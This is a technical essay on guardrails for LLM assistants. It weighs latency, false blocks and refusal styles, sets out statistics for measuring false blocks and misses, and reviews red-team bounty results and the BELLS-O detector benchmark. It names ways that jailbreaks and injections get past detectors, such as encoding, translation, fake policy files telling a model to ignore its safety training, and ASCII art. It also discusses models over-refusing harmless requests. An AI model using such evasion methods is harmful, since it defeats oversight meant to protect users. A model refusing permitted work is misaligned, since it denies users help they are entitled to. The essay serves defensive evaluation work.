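Users find silent delays harder to tolerate in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 participants at a university talk to nine virtual reality characters, which answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters did nothing during the wait, participants found those with a 6.5-second delay less engaging and less competent than those with a 1.5-second delay, and were less willing to talk to them again. When asked which character they liked least, 33 of the 54 participants chose one with a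 6.5-second delay, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

In some conditions, the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see" while the participant waited. This made the response seem faster with delays of 4 and 6.5 seconds, but it did not significantly improve engagement or any other ratings. A loading icon with a sound had no significant benefit.

A large output buffer is a serious problem for a voice assistant because the user waits in silence while it fills. If the assistant normally starts speaking after 1.5 seconds, and the application first collects 200 tokens at 50 tokens a second, the silence grows to 5.5 seconds. The application also can't release the output first and remove it later, as it could with text, because the user will already have heard it.

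During a long agent task, the user may not be waiting at the screen. Tan and colleagues suggest that in such tasks the length of a delay may matter less than how the system reports and schedules it. In a test of an in-car assistant with 45 participants, reporting intermediate results made multi-step tasks feel faster and raised trust, compared with staying silent until the final answer. An extra 400 ms for each of ten tool calls adds 4 seconds to a task that may take minutes.

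False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they accumulate over a task, just as slow checks do. At a 1% false-positive rate for each tool call, nearly 10% of harmless ten-call tasks would trigger at least one, again assuming independence. If the control requires confirmation after each alarm, a user who leaves for a meeting may return to find that the agent stopped after two minutes.

### How the style of refusal changes the reaction

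*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four styles of refusal with a full answer. A flat refusal declined in a few words. An explained refusal gave a reason, and a redirection offered help with a safer, related topic. Partial help, which the paper calls partial compliance, gave general information without actionable detail and didn't mention that the chatbot was withholding anything.

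The 480 US participants each used four chatbots, one for each of four kinds of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They sent each chatbot two ready-made questions, role-playing a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other, and rated the prewritten replies. Half of the 3,840 replies were full answers. Each participant saw every style of refusal once, and the pairing of styles with risks varied between participants. The table shows how ratings of refusals differed from ratings of full answers on a seven-point scale.

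| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial help | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Full answers scored 5.52 for satisfaction, compared with about 4.1 for partial help and about 2.1 for a flat refusal. Adding a reason to the refusal raised its rating by 0.77 points.

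These averages combine people playing harmless and malicious roles, but a false block affects only harmless users. A second model in the paper separates the two motives. Its summed coefficients show that among people with a harmless motive, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.94 points and partial help lowered it by 1.56. Among people with a malicious motive, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 2.95 points, a smaller drop than in the harmless group. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people with malicious motives react more negatively to refusals, but they base this on the interaction terms alone.

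The questions probably favour partial help. They included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", where a flat refusal is baffling and a general answer is almost as useful as a specific one. A security engineer who needs to know whether a particular exploit affects her server would get much less from a general answer.

Partial help can also mislead users, who may act on a deliberately vague answer because they think it is complete. Participants rated partial help as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, even though only the explained refusal told them that the chatbot had declined. An operator could reduce this risk by adding a sentence saying that the answer leaves out certain details, but Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the ratings would hold with that addition.

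A control that can only block cannot provide partial help. For that, the application has to send the flagged request either to a model instructed to stay general or to a less capable fallback model. The ratings suggest that users would prefer a weaker answer to none, but this evidence is indirect because participants did not compare a strong model with a weak one. Also, none later discovered that the application had switched models without telling them.

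### Whether false blocks drive users away more than delay

People who tune guardrails often assume that false blocks drive away more users than delay does. For a single request, the experiments support this. The largest significant difference between Tan's groups was 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, with slower answers scoring higher. A flat refusal lowered ratings by 2.98 points on the question about using the chatbot again. The two experiments used different tasks and participants, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The comparison is less clear for voice, because delay alone made Maslych's participants less willing to talk to a character again.

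An operator also has to consider how many people each problem affects. Suppose that the invented assistant's replies take 6 seconds, like the median in WildChat, and that an input check adds 0.4 seconds to all 1,000,000 of them. Chen and colleagues measured delay as the logarithm of one plus the number of seconds, and estimated a loss of 1.3 percentage points for each unit:

lost follow-up messages = 1,000,000 × 0.013 × ln(7.4 / 7) ≈ 720 a day

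If the assistant blocks everything its detector flags, it also produces 9,990 false blocks a day. These would prevent more follow-up messages than the delay if each block lowered the chance of another message by more than about 7 percentage points. With the highest of the paper's main estimates, 6.7 points per unit, this threshold rises to about 37 points. The calculation also assumes that the estimates hold for a change as small as 0.4 seconds.

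Follow-up messages are a poor measure of the harm from blocks, because a user who rewords a blocked request sends another message and so appears to have continued the conversation. Whether people come back on another day would be a better measure. On compar:IA, slower answers had no detectable effect on whether visitors returned within a week, so even for delay, there is only weak evidence that people leave the product rather than just end a conversation early.

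The evidence for the claim is uneven. The controlled experiments by Tan, Maslych and Zheng recorded only ratings and stated intentions, and none varied both delay and refusals. Chen's product data show what people did, but only in response to delay and display. Claims by operators and vendors are weaker still unless they include figures for both delay and refusals. compar:IA's designers expected faster answers to seem more reliable, but answers that appeared at once lost in the comparisons on their site.

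### What a block message should contain

Most people the hypothetical assistant blocks have done nothing wrong, so its message should be written for them, without a warning or an accusation. It needs to state what the control stopped, whether rephrasing could help, and how to appeal.

In the invoice example, a useful message might read: "The assistant tried to email your invoices to an address outside the company, but the email was not sent. The instruction may have come from the supplier's document, so rewording your request will not help. Your summary is in your drafts. If you recognise the address, you can ask IT to approve it, quoting reference 4821." The reference number lets an engineer find the stored decision. For an agent, the message should also list the steps already completed, so that the user does not repeat them. A voice assistant would have to keep the spoken message to a sentence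 or two and send the rest to a screen.

Experimental evidence supports giving a reason for a refusal. In Zheng's study, explained refusals scored better than unexplained ones, especially for transparency, but the study did not establish how specific the reason should be. Quoting the exact phrase that triggered a block helps an honest user fix the request but also shows an attacker what to change. A reasonable compromise is to name the category of risk but not the phrase or the score.

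Advice to rephrase makes sense only when the wording caused the block, as when a security manual sounds like an attack. If a rule forbids all email to outside addresses, rephrasing will not lift the block. Zheng's participants could not reply to a refusal, so the experiment could not test whether such advice helps or whether being able to appeal makes a false block easier to accept. An appeal can correct a mistake only if someone with the authority to reverse the decision reads it, and the refusal message should include the usual review time.

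## Measuring false blocks and misses in live traffic

Appeals understate the number of false blocks because they come only from users who notice a block and bother to object. Hardly anyone appeals against a miss. To find out how often a control is wrong, an operator has to sample its decisions, have someone judge them, and choose a denominator for the error rate.

### Four error rates for one control

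Suppose the operator of the hypothetical assistant halves the false-positive rate to 0.5%, keeps the detection rate at 95% and blocks everything the detector flags. The control now produces 4,995 false blocks a day. Suppose also that people use the assistant in sessions of 20 requests, that a regular user has 22 sessions a month, and that errors are independent.

| What the rate describes | Calculation | Result |
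|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 / 999,000 | 0.5% |
| Sessions with at least one false block | 1 − 0.995²⁰ | 9.5% |
| Regular users with at least one false block in a month | 1 − 0.995⁴⁴⁰ | 89% |
| Blocked requests that were harmless | 4,995 / 5,945 | 84% |

All four figures are correct, but a false-block rate means little without its denominator. A vendor would presumably quote the first figure, while an engineer who reads the blocked requests would get an impression that matches the last.

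Published comparisons sometimes mix rates with different denominators. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its system's flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported for Anthropic's earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers*. But the earlier figure is the increase in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, a net 19 conversations, whereas the newer one counts single queries. The two rates would be equivalent if conversations averaged between seven and eight queries and errors were independent. The newer paper's results table allows a fairer comparison because it gives a rate of 0.073% of production queries for a version of the older design. On that basis the rate fell by about a third, not 87%, although the two systems guarded different models.

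Error rates can also leave out refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models on screening 200 protein sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 94 of the sequences, including 37 harmless ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89, including 18 harmless ones. The models' error rates cover only the sequences they assessed, so the false-positive rates omit refusals of harmless sequences, which a biologist who submitted those sequences would count as errors.

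### Errors that cluster in certain users and subjects

The session figure of 9.5% assumes that every harmless request has the same chance of a false block. In practice the same people are blocked repeatedly, because they keep asking about the same things. *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by subject, gives some evidence of this. It reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged CV advice, programming questions close to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Sharma's classifiers, which guarded against chemical weapons, raised refusals on ordinary conversations by only 0.38 points, but false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions.

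An average false-block rate can hide a problem concentrated in one group of users. Suppose each session contains 20 harmless requests and security engineers account for 5% of sessions. If 8% of the engineers' requests are blocked, compared with about 0.1% of everyone else's, the overall rate is about 0.5%. About 81% of the engineers' sessions then include a false block, compared with 2% of other people's. Overall, 6% of sessions include one, which is lower than the 9.5% expected if false blocks were spread evenly, even though the assistant is much less useful to the engineers. Operators therefore need to report false blocks by subject, language and type of user as well as in total.

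*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes emotion classifiers that flagged a whole conversation if any one message triggered them. Longer conversations were therefore more likely to produce a false positive, which put the heaviest users at a further disadvantage because their conversations tended to be longer. A control that ends a session or suspends an account after one flag would have the same bias. Comparing users by flags per request avoids it.

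### Reviewing blocked requests

The most direct way to measure false blocks is to draw a random sample of blocked requests and have people judge them. With the original 1% false-positive rate, the assistant blocks 10,940 requests a day. Say that reviewers read 400 of these and find 365 harmless, or 91%. Another sample of 400 would give a slightly different figure, so the operator should report a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits proportions, including small ones. With p for the observed share, n for the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

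interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 88% to 94%, or roughly 9,600 to 10,200 false blocks a day, which is 0.96% to 1.03% of harmless requests. If the 400 reviewed requests had instead been drawn from all traffic, the sample would contain about four false blocks, and the interval would be much wider, from 0.4% to 2.5%.

The sample has to be random. If reviewers start with the highest scores, they will see mostly obvious attacks and conclude that the control is nearly always right. A sample of appeals would make false blocks look more common than they are.

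A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when errors are rare. If reviewers find no errors at all, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the control were known to be perfect. For that case there is the rule of three: after no errors in n independent items, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. It follows from asking which error rate r would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

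(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

If a sample of 3,000 harmless requests contains no false blocks, the true rate could therefore still be 0.1%, or about 1,000 false blocks a day on the invented assistant. Rates for individual groups are less certain because their samples are smaller. A group with 300 sampled requests and no errors could still have a rate of 1%. The rule also assumes that the requests are independent. If the 3,000 requests came from 50 users with repetitive jobs, they would provide much less information than 3,000 independent requests.

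Before anyone has labelled any traffic, the flag rate gives an upper bound on the share that is falsely blocked, because a control can only block what its detector flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a month-long shadow run in which Anthropic's system scored live traffic and logged its decisions without enforcing them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, so enforcement would have falsely blocked at most 0.05% of them. For the invented assistant, the bound is 1.09% of traffic and the true rate is 1.00%. The two are close because nearly all the flags are wrong. The bound would be much looser for a service under heavy attack.

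### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

A random sample of live traffic contains few difficult cases, so researchers have built test sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, an early example, includes questions such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" OR-Bench, which followed, is much larger. NotInject contains 339 harmless prompts with words that are common in prompt-injection attacks, to test whether an injection detector reacts to the words alone.

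Small test sets cannot separate good detectors from slightly better ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest for a guard called Arbiter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for a successor and presents this as an improvement. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the two rates correspond to 12 and 10 errors, and their 95% intervals overlap (2.8% to 8.2% and 2.2% to 7.2%).

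A false-positive rate is useful only alongside the detection rate at the same threshold, because a detector that never flagged anything would have no false positives. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a detector called JBShield rejected none of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.3%. The paper attributes such low rates to permissive detection rules.

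Results on the same test set may also measure different things. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the model declined. Without any guard, the study's model, the older Vicuna-7B, refused 16% of a sample of 400 OR-Bench prompts. Treating the total as the guard's error rate would therefore attribute the model's own refusals to the guard.

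An operator also can't assume that these rates will hold in live traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold of one activation probe so that it blocked 1% of 805 general instructions. On 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, 26% went unanswered with the probe in place, compared with 8% without any safeguard. An operator can use the test set to find which kinds of request cause errors and the live sample to estimate how often those requests occur.

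Precision carries over from tests to live traffic even less well, because it falls with the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks. Kumar's *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* describes a vendor's test with 200 injection attacks and 200 harmless questions, many about security. One detector caught 99% of the attacks with a precision of 75%, so it must have flagged about 33% of the harmless questions. With the same error rates, its precision at the invented assistant's base rate would be about 0.3%.

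### Five checks and the 41% claim

Guides to guardrails often warn that several accurate checks can together block too much legitimate traffic. In *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a guide from the software company Splunk, Bhavsar writes that five guards with 90% accuracy each would block 41% of legitimate traffic (1 − 0.9⁵). PremAI's *Production LLM Guardrails* gives the same figure in a table of system false-positive rates.

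That formula requires the false-positive rate, not accuracy, so the 41% holds only if each check flags exactly 10% of harmless requests. Accuracy combines errors on harmful and harmless items, so detectors with the same accuracy can have very different false-positive rates. On a test set that is half harmful, a detector that catches 81% of the harmful items and flags 1% of the harmless ones is 90% accurate, and so is one that catches 99% and flags 19%. If errors are independent, five detectors of the first kind would flag 4.9% of harmless traffic, and five of the second would flag 65%. In Kumar's test, a detector of personal data was 92.8% accurate and flagged none of the 185 clean samples, so all of its errors were misses.

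The calculation also assumes that the five checks, each of which flags 10% of harmless requests, err independently. The share of harmless requests blocked would be 10% if all five flagged the same requests, and 50% if no two ever flagged the same one. If the checks react to the same alarming words, the share will be closer to 10%. If only two of the five can block, while the others log or redact, the share falls to 19% even with independent errors.

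These corrections mostly make the problem look smaller, but checks can also interfere with one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards separately and then together on their 100 harmless counterparts, with these results:

| How they obtained the figure | Harmless prompts refused | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any safeguard refuses when tested alone | 60% | 50–69% |
| Calculated as if refusals were independent | 81% | – |
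| All seven running together | 83% | 74–89% |

Overlapping errors brought the first figure well below the estimate that assumed independence. But the combined system refused another 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, one by adding a system prompt that encourages refusal and the other by querying the model with altered copies of the request. Their effects can combine in ways that separate tests do not reveal. The independence formula seems to have come close to the measured result by luck, because overlap and interference roughly cancelled out.

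Bhavsar recommends keeping the combined false-positive rate below 2%. With five independent checks, each would need a rate of about 0.4%. For the invented assistant, a combined rate of 2% would still mean about 20,000 false blocks a day if every flag led to a block. The operator should measure the combined rate by running harmless traffic through the whole system, because it can't be reliably calculated from the rates of the individual checks.

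### Finding misses among allowed requests

Blocked requests are logged and can be reviewed, but normally nobody checks whether a control was right to allow a request. Allowed traffic is therefore unlabeled, and the operator cannot calculate a live detection rate from logs alone.

Estimating misses by random sampling would require reviewing a very large number of allowed requests. With the original detector, the assistant allows 989,060 requests a day, and 50 of them, or about one in 19,800, are misses. A random sample of 20,000 allowed requests contains one miss on average, and more than a third of samples that size contain none. If reviewers find exactly one, the 95% interval for the day's total misses is about 1 to 275.

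Misses are not spread evenly, however. If the detector is any good, many of them will have scores just below the blocking threshold, so reviewers can look harder there and correct for it afterwards. Each miss they find counts as the inverse of its sampling probability:

estimated misses = sum of 1 / (sampling probability) over all misses found

If reviewers read one in ten requests from some part of the traffic, each miss they find there counts as ten misses. In the following example, the control blocks at a score of 0.8.

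| Detector score | Allowed requests | Reviewed | Sampling probability | Misses found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 9,060 | 4,530 | 1/2 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 7,500 | 1/120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Total | 989,060 | 20,030 | | 21 | | 50 |

For the same effort, reviewers find 21 misses instead of one. The weights are essential because, without them, 21 misses in 20,030 requests would suggest more than 1,000 a day.

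One day of data leaves the estimate for the lowest band too uncertain. Finding no misses in 7,500 requests is compatible with up to 360 among the 900,000, and finding a single miss would have added 120 to the estimate. If the same results came back every day for 30 days, the interval for the two upper bands would narrow to roughly 46 to 54 misses a day, and the upper limit for the lowest band would fall to 12 a day. An operator could quote those figures as a usable estimate.

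Pinterest uses this approach to measure the share of views that go to content violating its policies. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) give every item its own sampling probability, based on its views and a risk score, rather than sorting items into bands. Across three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), on evaluation when positives are very rare, also favours such importance sampling over fixed bands because it usually reduces variance more.

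But an operator can concentrate the sample too much. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with weighting by views alone. When they used the fourth power of the score, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few items with enormous weights then dominated every estimate. A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, where a is the weight each item carries in the estimate:

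effective sample size = (Σa)² / Σa²

The effective sample size for the table above, with the weights 2, 10 and 120, is about 9,000 out of 20,030. The uneven weights cause this reduction, but here the extra misses found justify it. Dobi and colleagues also track the number of violating items, because the effective sample size can stay steady while the risk score gets worse at finding violations.

Every allowed request needs some chance of being selected for review, including requests without a score. A disguised attack may score close to zero, and if reviewers never check requests with such low scores, no weighting can reveal it. Selecting requests by the score of a second, different detector would probably find more of these attacks than using the score of the detector that missed them.

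*Clio* offers another way to look for misses, by comparing groups of conversations rather than single ones. Anthropic had a language model give each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, then compared each group's average score with how often the safety classifiers flagged it. The two measures were fairly well correlated (r = 0.71). The classifiers had probably missed something in groups with high concern but few flags, such as those with translated sexual content. Engineers can use this method to decide where to look, but it does not estimate a miss rate, and Anthropic warns that it cannot find a single rare case of extreme misuse. A miss also may not have led to harm, because the model itself may have refused.

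### Red teams and incident reports

Operators also pay people to attack the system, a practice called red teaming. This finds misses much faster than live sampling, but the number found depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and what earns a reward. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports serious vulnerabilities per thousand attack queries for four designs. The table gives these as rates per million, with intervals calculated from the counts.

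| Design | Vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Cascade with activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

All four intervals overlap. If the first and last designs were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 15% chance of a split at least this favourable to the last. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat every query as independent when one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea. Anthropic also changed the rewards and the target questions between some of the tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found attacks on the two-stage cascade that worked on every target question, although no participant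 in the programme had.

None of these figures measures the share of live attacks that succeed, but they are useful partly because they come from testing the whole system. In Anthropic's earlier bounty programme, which Sharma and colleagues describe, one apparent success turned out to come from a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. An evaluation of the classifier's scores alone would have counted this as a correct detection.

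Testing against a fixed set of known attacks overstates how well a control will hold up against people who adapt, though it is easier to run. Developers have often seen the same or similar attacks while building the detector. Real attackers also change their approach when they see refusals, which a fixed set doesn't capture. Even without adapting, a person who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once if the detector catches 95% of attempts and outcomes are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that defences which looked robust on fixed sets have repeatedly failed against attackers who worked on the deployed system.

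Incident reports come from real use, but only from people who notice harm and want it stopped. Someone who asked for harmful instructions and got them has no reason to report it, and the employee in the invoice example might never learn that the assistant had forwarded her files. At Pinterest, the measured share of views that went to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A rise in reports could mean more misses, but it could also follow a news story or a more visible report button. A confirmed incident still shows that at least one miss occurred, and engineers can add it to their tests.

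### How reliable the labels are

All these estimates depend on reviewers deciding which requests are harmful, and reviewers disagree. For example, a question about password cracking can look like an attack to some and homework to others. If two reviewers disagree on 20 of the 400 blocked requests in the earlier sample, the share of false blocks could shift by 5 percentage points depending on who is right. That adds about as much uncertainty as the sampling does. The operator can have experts settle the disputed cases under a written policy, and report a range for those that remain unclear. Hiding the detector's verdict and mixing in some allowed requests also helps keep reviewers from assuming that everything they see is suspicious.

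Overall agreement is a poor check on reviewers when harmful items are rare. If two reviewers each mark 20 of 20,000 requests as harmful, with no overlap, they agree on 99.8% of the requests but never agree that a request is harmful.

Kumar's vendor test gave the same sample different correct answers for different providers where their policies legitimately differ. This is reasonable for judging whether a product follows its own policy, but it makes the scores hard to compare for an operator choosing between products, because the same flag may count as correct for one provider and as an error for another.

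Reading 20,000 requests a day at one minute each would take more than 40 people working eight-hour days, so larger programmes use language models to label requests. Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained reviewer, judging both against labels settled by policy experts. The table shows the differences in percentage points for two policy areas, A and B.

| Labeller | Detection rate, A | False-positive rate, A | Detection rate, B | False-positive rate, B |
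|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three language-model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The single models varied widely, so changing the model could shift the measured miss rate even if the traffic stayed the same. A majority vote of three models came fairly close to a single human reviewer. A majority vote of three human reviewers did better than one reviewer, so a single human label is not a safe standard either.

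For rare harms, the labeller's false positives matter most. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content violates a policy, a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about as many false detections as real ones. Among the assistant's 989,060 allowed requests, misses are about 20 times rarer than those violations. The same labeller would wrongly mark about 989 of these requests as harmful, raising the weighted estimate from 50 misses to about 1,040.

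Statisticians have a correction for this. With r for the labeller's detection rate and f for its false-positive rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The formula works well when f is small compared with the measured rate. Here f is 0.100% and the measured rate is 0.105%, so if validation put f at 0.11%, the formula would return a negative number of misses. Measuring f precisely enough would take a very large number of confirmed harmless items.

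An easier method is to have people reread everything the labelling model marks as harmful. In the weighted sample of 20,030 requests, that is about 41 items, 21 of them real misses. Rereading removes the false detections but does not find the harmful requests that the model overlooked. If the model catches 90% of harmful requests, the operator can correct for this by dividing the estimate by 0.9. That rate has to be measured on harmful requests like those the detector misses, which are harder than average to identify. A labelling model from the same family as the detector may well overlook the same requests, and the estimate would then be too low without anything in the data to show it.

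## How current detectors compare on detection, false alarms, delay and cost

An operator who has not yet installed a control has no live decisions to sample and must choose a detector from published comparisons, many of which come from companies that sell detectors. BELLS-O, a benchmark that Waibl and colleagues built with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, is independent, as none of its authors works for a guardrail vendor. It is also unusually broad, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. Its results show that the best kind of detector depends on the task.

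### How BELLS-O tests detectors

For each system, the benchmark reports detection rate, false-positive rate, mean delay per prompt and cost per 1,000 prompts. It compares specialised detectors with general models, which receive only a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. It tests 24 systems on moderating requests, 23 on moderating answers, and 19 on detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection.

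The input moderation set contains 300 everyday requests and 1,100 plainly harmful ones, 100 in each of 11 categories such as cyber attacks and self-harm. The output moderation set has 1,000 harmful answers and 300 harmless ones. The jailbreak set has 19,049 prompts from four collections. For one of these collections, Waibl and colleagues disguised 720 requests, 100 of them harmless, in about nine ways each, for example by encoding the request, translating it into a less common language or hiding it in a fake configuration file. The prompt-injection set has 2,228 prompts from two public collections.

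Part of this test material is synthetic, and an uncensored model from the French developer Mistral wrote the first version. On that version, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful requests, far more than any other system. After a different model paraphrased the synthetic prompts, the small model's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' rates barely changed. Waibl and colleagues conclude that the small model had been picking up traces of the other Mistral model's writing style. An operator who generates test prompts with a language model could introduce the same bias.

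In the timing runs, each detector handled one prompt at a time. Open detectors mostly ran on a rented H100 GPU, and their times exclude network delay. Commercial services and most general models ran on their providers' machines, so their times include network delay from a single server in the United States.

### Three tasks, three results

The table lists leading systems for each task, plus GPT-5-mini as a jailbreak detector with fewer false alarms. The delay and cost figures for jailbreaks and prompt injection are averages over both tasks.

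| Task | Detector | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Mean delay | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input moderation | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.029 |
| Output moderation | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |
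| | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
| | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.049 |
| | GPT-5-mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.105 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
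| | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.066 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 s | $0.136 |

On content moderation, the best specialised detectors match the best general models, and the median specialised detector answers about five times faster than the median general model. The small differences in detection among the top performers mean little. Qwen3Guard caught 40 harmful requests that gpt-oss-120b missed, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 that Qwen3Guard missed, but this difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons made. Not all specialised detectors perform well. Llama Guard 4 detected 70.4% of harmful requests, OpenAI's free moderation service 74.1%, and Google's small ShieldGemma only 18.3%.

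Average detection rates also hide weaknesses on specific kinds of request that could make a detector unsuitable for a particular product. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% of harmful requests overall but only 66.6% of those about self-harm, a serious problem for a mental-health service. OpenAI's moderation service caught 38% of requests involving scams and other harmful manipulation.

General models did better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks. Their median false-positive rate on harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers was 14.2%, compared with 50.4% for specialised detectors, and their median detection rate was higher on three of the four collections. Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms than older or smaller models in the same family, but rarely caught more attacks. When the text was drawn in ASCII characters, 17 of the 19 systems detected less than half of the harmful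 requests. The other two, PIGuard and LLM Guard, also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless drawings, so they were probably reacting to the format.

Two dedicated detectors lead on prompt injection. Lakera Guard, a commercial service, detects 95.6% of attacks, and PIGuard, an open model, detects 92.1%, but the difference is too small for the test to distinguish them reliably. Their false-positive rates are 14.4% and 0.3%, respectively. If these rates held on the invented assistant, Lakera Guard would raise about 144,000 false alarms a day and PIGuard about 3,000. With 1,000 injection attempts a day, about 24% of PIGuard's flags would be correct, compared with 0.7% of Lakera Guard's.

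### What counts as a false alarm

The jailbreak result depends on how Waibl and colleagues label prompts. They label each prompt by what it asks for, so a harmless request in a suspicious wrapper counts as harmless. If someone asks how to tidy a sock drawer but puts the question inside a fake policy file with instructions to ignore safety training, flagging the prompt counts as a false alarm. Lakera Guard and PIGuard each flagged all 100 harmless prompts disguised as structured files, GPT-5.2 flagged 48, and GPT-5-mini flagged one.

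PIGuard's results depend heavily on the rule. Its mean false-positive rate is 58.5% on wrapped harmless prompts and 0.3% on the harmless prompts in the injection test. It seems to detect wrappers well, but a wrapper is a poor sign of harmful intent.

Some operators would want to block those wrappers. An employee has little reason to put a question about sock drawers inside a fake policy file, while an attacker might do so to test the wrapper before using it for a harmful request. For these operators, many of the false alarms in the table are correct flags. On the benchmark's own collection of disguised prompts, Lakera Guard detects 86% of harmful requests and GPT-5.2 detects 84%. If every disguised prompt counted as an attack, Lakera Guard would detect 81% and GPT-5.2 would detect 74%.

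Changing the labels would not fix every specialised detector's results. Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of the 300 everyday requests in the moderation test, which had no wrapper. PIGuard caught fewer than 7% of harmful requests disguised by placing them among harmless questions and answers. An operator whose users write fiction or paste in configuration files would also have good reason to keep the original labels.

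The prompt-injection test has the opposite bias. An instruction hidden in a document can be an attack even if the requested action is trivial, but the general models were asked about harm, not injection. A model that correctly answered "not harmful" was therefore counted as missing the attack. GPT-5.2 detected 96.0% of attacks in one collection and 36.5% in the other, where many of the injected instructions do little harm. Asking the models about injected instructions might narrow the gap considerably, but Waibl and colleagues did not test this.

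### How far the figures can be trusted

A false-positive rate of 0.0% on the moderation sets means no errors on 300 harmless items. The 95% interval extends to 1.3%, which would be about 13,000 false alarms a day on the hypothetical assistant. The result therefore doesn't establish that the true rate is below 0.1%. Waibl and colleagues ran the moderation tests five times, but repeating the same 300 prompts does not narrow the interval. They also left out borderline requests, which cause many of the errors in live traffic.

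The jailbreak rates are based on even less varied prompts. Of the 1,945 harmless prompts, 836 are versions of a single sentence, and another 899 come from 100 base requests. The test also includes only five dedicated detectors, so the median of 50.4% is the rate of the middle one, LLM Guard. Waibl and colleagues ran most specialised systems only on the task their developers built them for. They did not run Qwen3Guard on the jailbreak test, where it might have done better than the dedicated detectors.

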